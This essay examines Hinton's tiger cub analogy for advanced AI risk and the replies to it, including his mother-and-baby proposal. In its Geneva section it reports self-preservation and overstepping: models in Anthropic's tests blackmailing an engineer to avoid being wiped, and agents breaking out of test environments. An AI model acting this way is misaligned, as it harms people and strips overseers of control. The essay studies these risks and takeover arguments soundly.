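# Geoffrey Hinton's tiger cub analogy for the risks of advanced AI

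## What Hinton said in April 2025 and the argument it makes

Geoffrey Hinton's tiger cub analogy compares people developing artificial intelligence to someone raising a tiger cub, a charming animal that may kill its owner once grown. Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a computer scientist who has spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that underlies them. He left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript, he gives several reasons, including that he was 75 and thought he should retire anyway. He had also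 come to believe that AI would overtake people sooner than he had thought. He changed his mind while looking for a way to run large language models (the basis of today's chatbots, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) on low-power analog hardware. The work convinced him that digital machines have an advantage no brain can match, because many copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned.

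A few terms come up whenever Hinton talks about this. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools as well as answering questions. A subgoal is something an agent seeks because it helps with its main goal. In Hinton's example, an agent that has to get a traveller from Europe to North America must first get the traveller to an airport. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and takeover means AI systems taking control from people against their will. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

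### The interview

Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton in Toronto, at the offices of the investment firm Radical Ventures, and CBS (2025) aired the full conversation on 26 April, some weeks after recording it. CBS News printed the analogy in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Hinton said that the best way to understand the situation "emotionally" is that "we are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub". Unless you can be very sure that the grown animal won't want to kill you, he added, "you should worry".

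The word "emotionally" matters because Hinton was using the tiger cub to make a fairly abstract risk feel real, not as evidence for it. He already believed AI was dangerous on other grounds, but the belief had not sunk in, even with him. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, which has the longest quotations from the interview, reports him saying that he does not despair, mainly because "even I find it very hard to take it seriously". Whether the feeling fits the risk depends on the argument behind the analogy.

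Hinton put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", and said that he unfortunately agreed with Elon Musk on this. He seemed more confident that the probability was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and he thought pretty much all the experts could agree on that. Although this range rules out very little, any probability within it is too high to ignore.

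Hinton had become more worried since his previous interview with Silva-Braga, in 2023, partly because of AI agents. He said agents are more dangerous than systems that only answer questions because "they can do things in the world". He thought there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years. He wanted AI companies to spend something "like a third" of their computing power on safety research. CBS News asked the companies he had mentioned what share they spent at the time, and none gave a number.

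The interview is the earliest use of the tiger cub found so far, but Hinton gives many talks and may have used it earlier. In 2024 he explained the same worry in other ways. In May he talked with Thompson about why gaining control would be a useful subgoal for almost any agent. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded that December, he compared training an AI system to bringing up a child, whom no sensible parent would teach to read from the diaries of serial killers. He also mentioned a baby's control over its mother, an image he would return to in August 2025. He used the tiger analogy again in Geneva in July 2025, where, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

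### The reasoning, step by step

Two sentences on television are not an argument, but it is not hard to reconstruct the one Hinton had in mind:

1. The cub is harmless now because it is weak.
2. It will grow strong enough to kill its owner.
3. Its behaviour now is poor evidence of its adult disposition, meaning how it will tend to act across situations, including ones in which nobody has yet seen it.
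4. If the owner is wrong about the animal, the owner cannot undo the mistake.
5. So the owner must show that the animal is safe before it grows up, and should worry until then.

The argument puts the burden of proof on showing that the cub will be safe, so it holds even if the adult probably won't attack. If the risk is 10% to 20%, as Hinton estimates, most such cubs would grow up to be no trouble, but the owner would still be foolish to relax because the bad outcome is permanent. The analogy probably makes the risk seem higher than that, though, since few people who imagine a full-grown tiger loose in the house would picture an 80% to 90% chance that all goes well.

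With a real tiger, the first three premises come from experience, since people have watched many tigers grow up. That experience makes the comparison quickly persuasive, but the premises need separate evidence when applied to AI.

People know how big a tiger cub will get, but the claim that AI systems will far surpass people is a forecast. Hinton bases it on the pooling of knowledge between copies and the speed of recent progress, and neither reason depends on the analogy. The analogy assumes that a chatbot is harmless because it lacks the means to do harm, as a young cub does, but its developers' training might also explain this, in part or in full.

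The argument depends mostly on the adult animal's disposition. A Labrador puppy is also weak, will grow many times heavier, and can kill a person as an adult. Yet hardly anyone would worry if Hinton had used one in his analogy, because people know what adult Labradors are like. His version is alarming because of what people know about adult tigers. Nobody has seen the adult form of AI, so assuming that it is a tiger assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute.

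Hinton's wording partly answers this objection. He said that the owner has to be very sure the grown animal will not want to kill, and an owner who doesn't know the cub's species cannot be very sure of that. On this reading, the argument rests on uncertainty about AI rather than on the known danger of tigers. This is also closer to what he said in December 2024, when he called people "crazy" for being certain either that all will be fine or that AI will take over. A cub of unknown species would have been a more accurate image, though much less effective on television.

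If anything, the analogy understates how permanent the harm from AI could be. When a tiger kills its owner, other people survive, and some of them can shoot it. If the owner stands for everyone, nobody is left to help. But this holds only if an AI takeover would be complete and lasting, and the analogy gives no reason to believe that it would be.

The analogy also substitutes strength for intelligence. A tiger overpowers its owner, but Hinton fears that AI will outwit people. In the same interview he argued that, where the gap in intelligence is large, there are very few cases of the less intelligent party being in control. People can keep adult tigers in zoos because they are cleverer than tigers, which fits his claim, but the owner in his analogy stands for people who have become the less intelligent party. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already made the point without using an animal.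 In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he wrote that creating agents much more intelligent than people calls for extreme caution, and he thought the same would apply to new biological agents. As a counterpoint, he noted that people will control many aspects of the process by which they build such agents, whereas someone who takes in a cub controls almost nothing about what it has inherited.

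### How much a gentle cub proves

The premise about disposition sounds like a matter of taste, but a little probability makes it sharper. What follows is an illustration, with invented numbers. Say the owner starts with a 15% chance that the adult will be dangerous, the middle of Hinton's range. Each gentle day is a piece of evidence, and Bayes's rule gives its value:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a gentle day if dangerous ÷ chance of a gentle day if safe)

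A 15% chance is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. If cubs that will become dangerous are exactly as gentle as cubs that will not, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the odds don't change. After ten gentle days, or a thousand, the owner should still put the chance of danger at 15%.

If the two kinds of cub differ slightly, with dangerous ones gentle on 90% of days and safe ones on 95%, each gentle day multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Ten independent gentle days multiply them by about 0.58, which brings the odds to 0.103 and lowers the chance of danger from 15% to roughly 9%. Most people would not call that "very sure". A hundred such days would bring the chance below 0.1%, and the owner could then reasonably stop worrying.

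So a long record of good behavior can be strong evidence or no evidence at all, whatever its length. Its value depends as much on whether the observations are independent as on the percentages. If conditions are so alike on all ten days that a cub that is gentle on one is bound to be gentle on the rest, the ten days count as a single observation and the chance falls only to about 14%. A cub's small size is the condition that stays the same every day.

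*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues released two months before the broadcast, offers a reason to think that the fraction really is close to 1 for AI. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In the paper's example, a trainer rewards a bear cub's good behaviour with fish. The cub grows into a grizzly, understands its own strength, and sees that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. A cub that wants to please and a cub that only wants fish will behave alike as long as the trainer can keep hold of the fish, so the trainer cannot use the training record to tell them apart. This improves on Hinton's version in one respect, since the danger comes from how people trained the animal and not just from its species. The case is still hypothetical. The paper cites only weak forms of such tampering with rewards,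 in scenarios that researchers had set up. It also compares some current safety methods to a cage around the cub. Nobody can test that cage against the adult's strength, because nobody has seen the adult.

### A lion and an owl

A similar story appears in Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, first performed in 458 BC, in which the chorus sings of a man who raised an unweaned lion cub in his house. At first the cub was gentle. Children loved it, it amused the old, and it lay in people's arms like a baby and fawned for food. In time it showed the character it inherited from its parents, slaughtering the flocks and filling the house with blood. The chorus is comparing the cub to Helen, whom Troy welcomed and who brought the city to ruin.

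Aeschylus's story also has a weak and charming infant that grows up and whose early behaviour is misleading, but Aeschylus is firmer than Hinton about the cause. The lion kills because of what it inherited. The man had tamed it, which means he had accustomed one animal to people during its life. He could not have domesticated it, because domestication changes a population's inherited behaviour by breeding over many generations. The chorus also tells the story after the disaster, as something inevitable, while Hinton's owner can still act and does not know how the animal will turn out.

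The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable that lacks an ending for this reason. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide an owl would be a great help and set off to find an egg or an abandoned chick. One of them objects that they should learn to tame an owl before bringing one home. The others answer that finding an egg is hard enough and taming can wait. The few who stay behind to work on taming soon find it difficult without an owl to practise on, and they fear the flock will return before they have an answer.

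Bostrom's version includes two things that Hinton's two sentences leave out. The first is usefulness, which any account of why people build AI has to include. The sparrows want an owl because it would help them, whereas nobody needs a tiger. The second is that the sparrows do not have the owl yet, so one of them can object that they should learn to tame owls before getting one. Hinton made a similar request when he asked AI companies to devote a third of their computing power to safety research.

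### The headlines

Few headlines about the interview mentioned the cub. CBS News itself led with the warning that AI could take control, and FOX 5 NY's headline, *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025), matches what most readers would have taken away. The exception was Fortune. The headline of Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025) included both the animal and the condition that you should worry unless you know it won't turn on you.

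TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* obscured Hinton's condition. It mentioned the cub in a subheading rather than the headline, with the question of whether AI was a cub that could someday kill you. It also cut the quotation off before "you should worry", which left the "unless" clause without a main clause. The article did sensibly add that people who use chatbots to make funny pictures are much like people cooing over the cub.

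CBS News's written article and TechSpot both gave Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate without the words "wild guess", which Nolan kept. TechSpot also quoted the tiger cub analogy in full and, unusually, included an opposing view, LeCun's 2023 comment that the supposed threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". The worst error was in PPC Land's headline, which turned Hinton's guess that superintelligence might arrive in 4 to 19 years into a warning of a takeover within two decades. In the analogy, this would mean that the cub kills its owner as soon as it grows up.

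## Geneva and Shanghai, July 2025: how the cub could turn dangerous and what its owner can do

In April, Hinton told people to worry about the grown tiger but did not explain how a computer program could come to resemble one. He explained more on 9 July 2025, when Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic interviewed him again, this time by video link at a conference in Geneva. "You better worry a lot about what happens when it grows up," Hinton said of the cub. He then said, "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you."

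Hinton may not have said that last part. The Digital Watch transcript, which is also machine-made, attributes it to him, but it often changes the speaker's name a sentence or more late, and the next words are clearly Thompson's. It also puts Hinton's opening answer under Thompson's name and several of Thompson's questions under Hinton's. It matters little who made the joke, since Hinton had brought up blackmail himself shortly before.

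### Why an agent would seek power

More power usually makes an agent's main goal easier to reach, whatever that goal is. An agent clever enough to notice this has a reason to get more power, even if nobody told it to. It also has a reason to survive, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. Hinton first called this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

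Unlike the April version, the corrected analogy gives a reason to think that an AI's good behaviour now is poor evidence of how it will behave later. A tiger inherits its instincts, and a keeper can look them up. If Hinton is right, the danger in AI comes from applying intelligence to almost any goal, so a system might show no sign of danger while it is too weak to work out a dangerous plan or carry it out.

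Still, an agent's reason to seek power can be outweighed. Hinton added "other things being equal", and for most tasks they aren't. An agent that books flights might book them more reliably if it controlled the airline, but trying to take it over would be slow and risky, and would probably make someone switch the agent off. If training has gone well, it would also conflict with the agent's other aims, such as obeying the law. The argument shows that agents have a standing reason to seek power, which gets stronger as power becomes easier to take. Whether their other aims outweigh that reason depends on training.

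### Ten billion sentences

Thompson then asked how the cub would "devour everyone in this room". (The two had to clarify that Hinton's 20% was the chance of it eating everybody, not the share of people it would eat.) Hinton answered with the advantage that had originally changed his mind about AI, the ability of identical copies to pool what they learn, and this time he gave figures for it.

The strengths of a neural network's connections are numbers called weights. During training, a computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the network's errors. Developers can run many copies of one network on different data, average the gradients, and apply the same change to every copy.

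People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to use sentences, and Hinton puts a sentence at about 100 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at once. Even at one bit per weight, the comparison is:

1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10,000,000,000 sentences

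At a sentence a second, saying all that would take a person about 317 years.

The figure exaggerates the advantage because it measures how much the copies can send rather than how much they learn. Gradients from different data overlap and contain a lot of noise, while a short sentence can teach an expert a great deal. Pooling also requires copies of the same network. A smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, but according to Geopolitechs (2025), Hinton pointed out in Shanghai that this is again slow, at about 100 bits a sentence. Even if the true advantage were a million times smaller, each exchange would still convey as much as ten thousand sentences.

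This helps explain why the cub might outgrow its owner, but not why it would attack. Hinton said that digital intelligences "may not need us", except perhaps to keep the power stations running, but not needing people is hardly a motive for killing them. The motive has to come from the subgoals, because people who can switch an agent off, or who control resources it could use, are obstacles to those subgoals.

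### The blackmail test

When Thompson asked what worried him most about current models, Hinton mentioned a large language model that had decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. The case comes from a test that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described in its safety report on the Claude 4 models. Willison quotes the description in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after Anthropic's follow-up study. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

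The follow-up study, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tried similar scenarios on 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the blackmail scenario, the model worked as an agent at a fictional company, where an executive was having an affair and planned to wipe the model. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both a threat to themselves and a conflict over goals. xAI's Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that using the affair would be "risky and unethical", but then recommended it as perhaps the most effective way to delay the wipe. This is close to Hinton's description of a system working out that it has to survive.

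The main objection came from Anthropic itself, which stressed that it had limited the models' choices to push them towards certain actions, according to Fortune (2025). The researchers also said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. A rate of 96% in such a scenario therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the models could always have let Kyle go ahead. And when the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, so having a usable secret was not enough to cause the blackmail. The experiment showed a real tendency under pressure, but not how often that pressure would arise outside a test.

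Hinton also said of the model, "It wasn't trained to do that", and added that it had learned to by absorbing text from the internet. Absorbing text is a form of training, though he was surely right if he meant that nobody set out to teach the model blackmail. The text includes plenty of stories in which someone exploits a guilty secret, and quite a few in which a computer refuses to be switched off. The model's situation, with an affair, a deadline and an incriminating email, resembled the plot of a thriller. So the model may have reasoned from its goals, as Hinton believes, or it may have continued a familiar plot in the usual way.

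We can't tell from the blackmail rates alone, or from Grok's written reasoning, whether the models are copying stories or reasoning from their goals, since characters in thrillers reason like that too. The blackmail would harm Kyle either way, but the cause matters for what happens as models improve. If the stories are to blame, developers might fix the problem by choosing different training text. If the models are reasoning from their goals, better models should be better at it, whatever text they were trained on.

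Developers have known about this scenario since June 2025 and can train against it, so a newer model's perfect score might show only that it has learned not to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Failures that nobody staged are more informative. TMTPost's *“AI教父”辛顿警告*, a news brief from August 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases that year of models breaking out of restricted test environments and trying to attack other systems. Meta had disclosed that one of its agents broke into another organisation's system. Hinton called incidents of this kind worrying. They support his fear of losing control better than his account of why it would happen, because they did not involve blackmail and the brief gives no sign that the agents were trying to protect themselves.

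### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had spoken to Thompson at the same conference a day earlier, and Thompson asked Hinton about two of LeCun's objections. One was that current AI is too limited to be very dangerous because it has no model of the world, learns mostly from text, and can't plan. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all three respects and was already very good at persuading people.

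Thompson also brought up *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers in which reasoning models broke down as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton thought people were drawing entirely the wrong lesson from it. He compared the models to a young adult who solves easy problems, takes longer over harder ones and gives up on the hardest, and whom nobody would describe as unable to reason. Thompson asked whether a model that gives up could ever solve the problems involved in doing serious harm to society. "It depends how smart they get," Hinton said. That is a fair answer, but it depends on a forecast of how capable the models will become.

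LeCun's position is less reassuring than Thompson's summary of it. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, partly because they do the same amount of computation for every word they produce, however hard the question. Models can partly get around this by first writing out long chains of reasoning. In Hinton's terms, LeCun thinks this cub will not grow into a tiger. But he has no doubt that some other design will match or surpass people, possibly within a decade.

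He has kept to this view since leaving Meta. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying in 2026 that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, though he grants that they are superhuman at translation and some coding. That concession is significant because a system with superhuman coding skills could do a lot of damage to computer networks without understanding the physical world.

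The other objection was that AI is unlikely to turn against people because, as Thompson put it, "we would have to design bad intention into them". Hinton's point about subgoals is a good reply, since harmful behaviour could arise from them without anyone designing it. But LeCun himself had argued that people would design safety in. He proposes systems that can only pursue a given objective within guardrails, which would make them "safe by construction". He admitted that choosing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", but he thought an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner you fly on is to blow up.

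Hinton's reply is weaker against this version. If the guardrails forbid seizing power and have no gaps, it doesn't matter how useful power would be. But an agent searching for the best way to reach its objective would be rather good at finding gaps. The jetliner comparison has a similar weakness, because aircraft became safe over decades while engineers could learn from crashes. LeCun expects AI to allow some of this learning too, because he thinks it will progress gradually through systems about as clever as a rat or a cat.

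LeCun and Hinton are partly talking about different kinds of AI. LeCun is describing a system that engineers will specify in advance, like an aircraft, while Hinton is describing today's systems, which developers train and then test to find out what they have made. The tiger cub analogy fits today's systems much better.

### A good tiger to guard the others

Thompson suggested that people raising a whole series of cubs could raise the most powerful one to keep the others at bay. Hinton's direct answer is missing from the transcript, which jumps to another subject mid-sentence. Near the end, though, he expressed a similar hope. He wanted international research institutes to work on making AI benevolent, and on making sure that the most powerful systems are benevolent. Then, when bad actors train malevolent systems, the benevolent ones can keep control of them "because we won't be able to".

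The plan relies on people getting one or a few cubs right, so that those can guard against the many dangerous ones. People would have to be very sure of the strongest system, which is also the one they are least able to overrule. Having several guards wouldn't help much if they were all copies of one network, since they would share its flaws. The guards would also have to stay ahead of every system that a reckless developer or government might build. But if Hinton is right that people won't be able to restrain such systems themselves, it is hard to see what else could.

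### Two choices in Shanghai

Hinton spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, seventeen days after Geneva, on his first visit to China. There he extended the analogy to what the tiger's owner can do about the danger. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying that keeping a tiger is generally a bad idea, but that anyone who does has two choices: "either train it so that it doesn't attack you, or eliminate it". For AI, he said, "we have no way to eliminate it". The exact words are uncertain because the English text of the speech in Geopolitechs reads like a translation back from Chinese, but the reports agree on the substance.

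Hinton ruled out eliminating AI for two reasons. First, it is too useful to give up in healthcare, education, work on climate change and the search for new materials, and if one country abandoned it, others would not. Second, it may later become too clever to remove. He said that switching off a superintelligent system is unrealistic because the system would talk its operators out of doing so as easily as an adult can manipulate a three-year-old.

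Only the second reason describes something people would be unable to do. The first is a prediction that they won't want to, and it leaves out the option of keeping AI at its present size. Hinton has stuck to that prediction. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said in October 2026 that AI development would not stop, and called for companies to prove that their most advanced models are safe before release, as drug makers must with new medicines.

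Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Hinton's warnings spread quickly on Chinese social media, and that unnamed reporters summed them up with the idiom *yang hu wei huan*, to rear a tiger and invite disaster. An early form of the saying appears in Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, from around 100 BC. When Liu Bang, the future founder of the Han dynasty, was about to let his weakened rival Xiang Yu withdraw, his advisers warned that this would be rearing a tiger and leaving himself a disaster. He took their advice, attacked and won.

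So the idiom's advice is to kill the tiger while it is weak, which Hinton thought people could not do with AI. A Chinese headline listed by DoNews' *辛顿* came closer to his conclusion by saying that people must train AI well, as they would when rearing a tiger. But it made the project sound more sensible than he did.

### Sharing the research

With elimination ruled out, the remaining option is training, and Hinton admitted that nobody yet knows how to train a highly intelligent system to be reliably benevolent. He proposed an international community of AI safety institutes, in which each country would research the problem and share its results. He did not expect much cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or misinformation, where countries' interests conflict, but he did expect it on preventing an AI takeover, which no government wants. "People cooperate when interests are aligned,"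 he told Jin and Qian. Sharing a good method would also protect the country that developed it, since a rival's AI could escape control and threaten everyone.

The proposal relies on separating methods that make AI benevolent from methods that make it smart, so that countries can share the first and keep the second secret. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* also highlighted this distinction. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, questioned the separation in a public conversation with Hinton after the speech. Zhou said that Newton's laws work for slow objects but fail near the speed of light, and that a method that keeps one system benevolent might likewise fail on a much more intelligent one. Hinton agreed that the methods would probably have to change as systems got smarter. Asked whether one method could work at every level,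 he said, "That's my hope. It may not be achievable."

If Zhou is right, the country with the most advanced AI would gain the least from sharing, because nobody else would have tested a method on a system like its own. Hinton's proposal also depends on separating safety methods from methods that make AI more capable, and the two sometimes overlap. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them more polite and less harmful, but it also made them far more useful, which gives developers a reason to keep the training methods secret. Some safety research, such as ways of testing whether a model is deceiving people, can probably be shared without giving much away, but it may not include the methods that matter most.

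Dong Ting of Tsinghua University doubted the consensus. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's speech, and argues that countries now compete over how to define the risk. In Dong's view, talk of existential danger from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies essential partners in controlling those models, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai at the same conference where Hinton spoke, which lends some support to Dong's point.

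But a danger can be real even if a country exaggerates it for its own advantage. Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards are essential however people define the risk, and objects mainly to the pursuit of a single global framework. Hinton was asking for much less. Under his plan, governments need to agree only that they do not want to lose control to AI, and they can keep competing over nearly everything else.

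## August 2025 to late 2026: the mother and baby, and the replies to Hinton

In Shanghai, Hinton said the tiger's owner should train it not to attack, and admitted that nobody knew how. On 12 August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he suggested an aim for the training, saying developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that a superintelligence would look after people as a mother looks after her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him calling mother and baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He had mentioned mother and baby in December 2024, but in Las Vegas he turned the example into a proposal.

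### What the baby controls

A baby can't outwit or overpower its mother, so it gets its way only because she cares. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in Hobart, Hinton explained that mothers evolved to find a baby's crying unbearable and get a hormonal reward for looking after it.

The tiger cub's owner starts out in control and hopes to keep it, whereas the mother and baby analogy describes a future in which people have given up control and are still safe. Hinton was open about giving up control. Boran (2026), in a column for TechCentral.ie, quotes him as saying he wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says people must stop expecting to be the boss and think, "no, we're the babies".

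The mother also has to meet a higher standard than the tiger, because she has to want her baby to do well. The tiger's owner needed to be very sure only that the grown animal would not want to kill. A superintelligence with no wish to kill could still be a disaster if it was indifferent to people and wanted the land and electricity they were using.

The baby's control is limited, though. It can get its mother to feed it at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, which people in Hinton's analogy never would. Hinton partly answers this. In the TMTPost interview he says that mothers still care about a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are, and according to Stellar Moments he wants AI whose main goal is to help people reach their potential. Such an AI could leave people a good deal of freedom, but it would decide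 how much.

The mother and baby are not quite the only model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. A fungus with no brain can steer an ant up a plant stem to a spot that suits the fungus, and company owners often control employees who are cleverer than they are. Neither case helps much, because the fungus depends on a long evolutionary history with ants, and the owners depend on contracts and courts run by people about as clever as the employees.

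### Would the care last?

A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, including whatever made it care. Hinton replies that it wouldn't want to. He told TMTPost that most mothers, if asked whether they would like to switch off their maternal instincts, would say no because they realise it would be bad for the baby. Here his argument about subgoals supports safety, since changing a goal would be a poor way of reaching it. However, if developers mistakenly produced a system that cared about something close to human welfare but not quite the same, it would resist correction for the same reason.

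Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* uses Hinton's argument about subgoals against him. He thinks an AI will work out for itself that it must survive, whereas developers would have to train it to care about people. The essay argues that when the two conflict, the AI will choose survival. This seems to get the priorities wrong, because survival is only a subgoal. An agent that mainly wants people to be safe has no reason to save itself at their expense, just as a parent may run into a burning house to save a child. The objection holds if care is one trained preference among many, which is probably closer to what developers can produce today.

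The argument from competition is harder to answer, and Hinton has presented much of it himself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that at a summit in New York in May 2026, Hinton traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands, which favoured loyalty to one's own side and nastiness to the other. He expected the race between AI companies to lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

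A standard result in biology, Hamilton's rule, shows why maternal care is a special case. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

A mother and her child have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors care that sacrifices one unit of her reproductive success if the child gains more than two. People and AI systems share no genes. With relatedness at zero, relatedness times benefit is zero however much people benefit, and selection would work against any care that requires a sacrifice. Something else has to reward that care. At present developers decide which models to copy, and customers or regulators could make them prefer the caring ones. But Hinton's proposal ends with people no longer in control, and they may then no longer make that choice.

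Hinton's point about the mother's instincts concerns what one system would choose, so it doesn't address competition between systems. A system might always care about people and still fall behind a rival that devotes no resources to them. To prevent that, the caring systems would have to come first and stay strong enough to restrain the others, like the benevolent guards he hoped for in Geneva.

Other critics dislike the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped make Hinton's neural networks famous, disagreed with him at the same Las Vegas conference. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which is hard to reconcile with putting people in the position of a baby. Boran called the image a dated view of motherhood and asked for governance and accountability instead.

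Hinton would probably reply that people won't have the choice. He argued in Las Vegas that trying to keep the machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. If he is right, a caring superintelligence is better than an uncaring one, whatever its effect on our dignity. Li's position is much stronger if people can still decline to build something they can't control. Boran's request makes sense either way, since somebody would have to check a company's claim that its new model cares about people.

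### A child that fetches water

In November 2025 someone asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and he said, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a paper from Semmelweis University in Hungary, quotes that answer and tries to begin the work. It reverses the roles, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so one neural network brings up another and then leaves.

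The child lives in a very small simulated world. A few people, at first only Anna and Béla, sometimes get thirsty, and the child has two steps to bring them water. The water may be poisoned. The child can hand it over, replace it, or earn a reward by working on a task of its own. Balogh suggests that parents imagine the task as a video game.

During the upbringing, the mother network stops harmful actions and teaches the child to grade every action between 0 and 1. The grade reflects the worst harm that could still follow if the child chose well from then on. Bringing clean water gets 1, missing a deadline 0.2 and poisoning someone 0. A veto then removes every action graded below 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, the veto removes all but the highest-graded one. The child then takes whichever remaining action gives it the most reward.

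Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left. Playing on for one step hurts nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it, so it scores 0.2. Handing over the water now scores 0. Only replacing the water passes the veto.

Balogh uses a veto because weaker methods fail when the reward for a harmful action is large enough. If the child instead multiplied that reward by 0.2, a harmful action worth 100 would still count as 20 and beat a harmless one worth 10. Balogh proves that a large enough reward will always override a multiplier of this kind, but that no reward can override the veto.

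The protected networks caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes. In a second small world, where the child prepares a reply before saying it, the networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. Without the ability to look ahead, the child could miss deadlines it might have met.

When Balogh trained the mother network only on what the child actually did, its error on that behaviour was a negligible 0.000001, but its error across all combinations of situation and action was between 13% and 27%. The network had learned to judge little beyond the behaviour it was trained on, which put it in roughly the position of an owner who has only ever watched a gentle cub. Training it on actions the child hadn't chosen removed the gap. That is possible when someone can list every action, but nobody can do so for a chatbot.

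The care measure in the main construction covers only 27 kinds of situation. The designer also decides in advance what counts as harm and prevents the child from changing the veto. The child is therefore more like a restrained animal than a mother who doesn't want to leave. Balogh says plainly that the paper has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism and does not measure whether the child had become more capable than its mother, the two things Hinton most needs to know. The paper does support his view that care and capability can be separate, at least in a world this simple.

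### The tiger in 2026, and the aliens

Hinton kept using the tiger analogy alongside the mother and baby. In the Hobart lecture, which Stellar Moments summarised in January 2026, he used the tiger to explain the problem and the mother to present his answer. He also said the owner could keep the tiger drugged, a third option besides the two he gave in Shanghai, but he thought this unreliable. The AI equivalent would presumably be restrictions that someone has to maintain for as long as the system runs, and that fail the first time anyone neglects them.

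In September 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV used the analogy in the headline of an interview, *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026). "You have" is more pointed than the April 2025 wording, "we are like somebody who has", because it addresses the viewer directly.

The tiger doesn't appear in the two main written accounts of Hinton's June 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, the Mind Revolution essay and Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. In those accounts, he talked about designing AI to care. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety* quotes him as "more optimistic than I was a year or two ago", partly because of that approach and partly because of Bengio's idea of building systems that make predictions but can't act. Such a system would be much less of a worry than the tiger, provided that nobody followed its advice without thinking.

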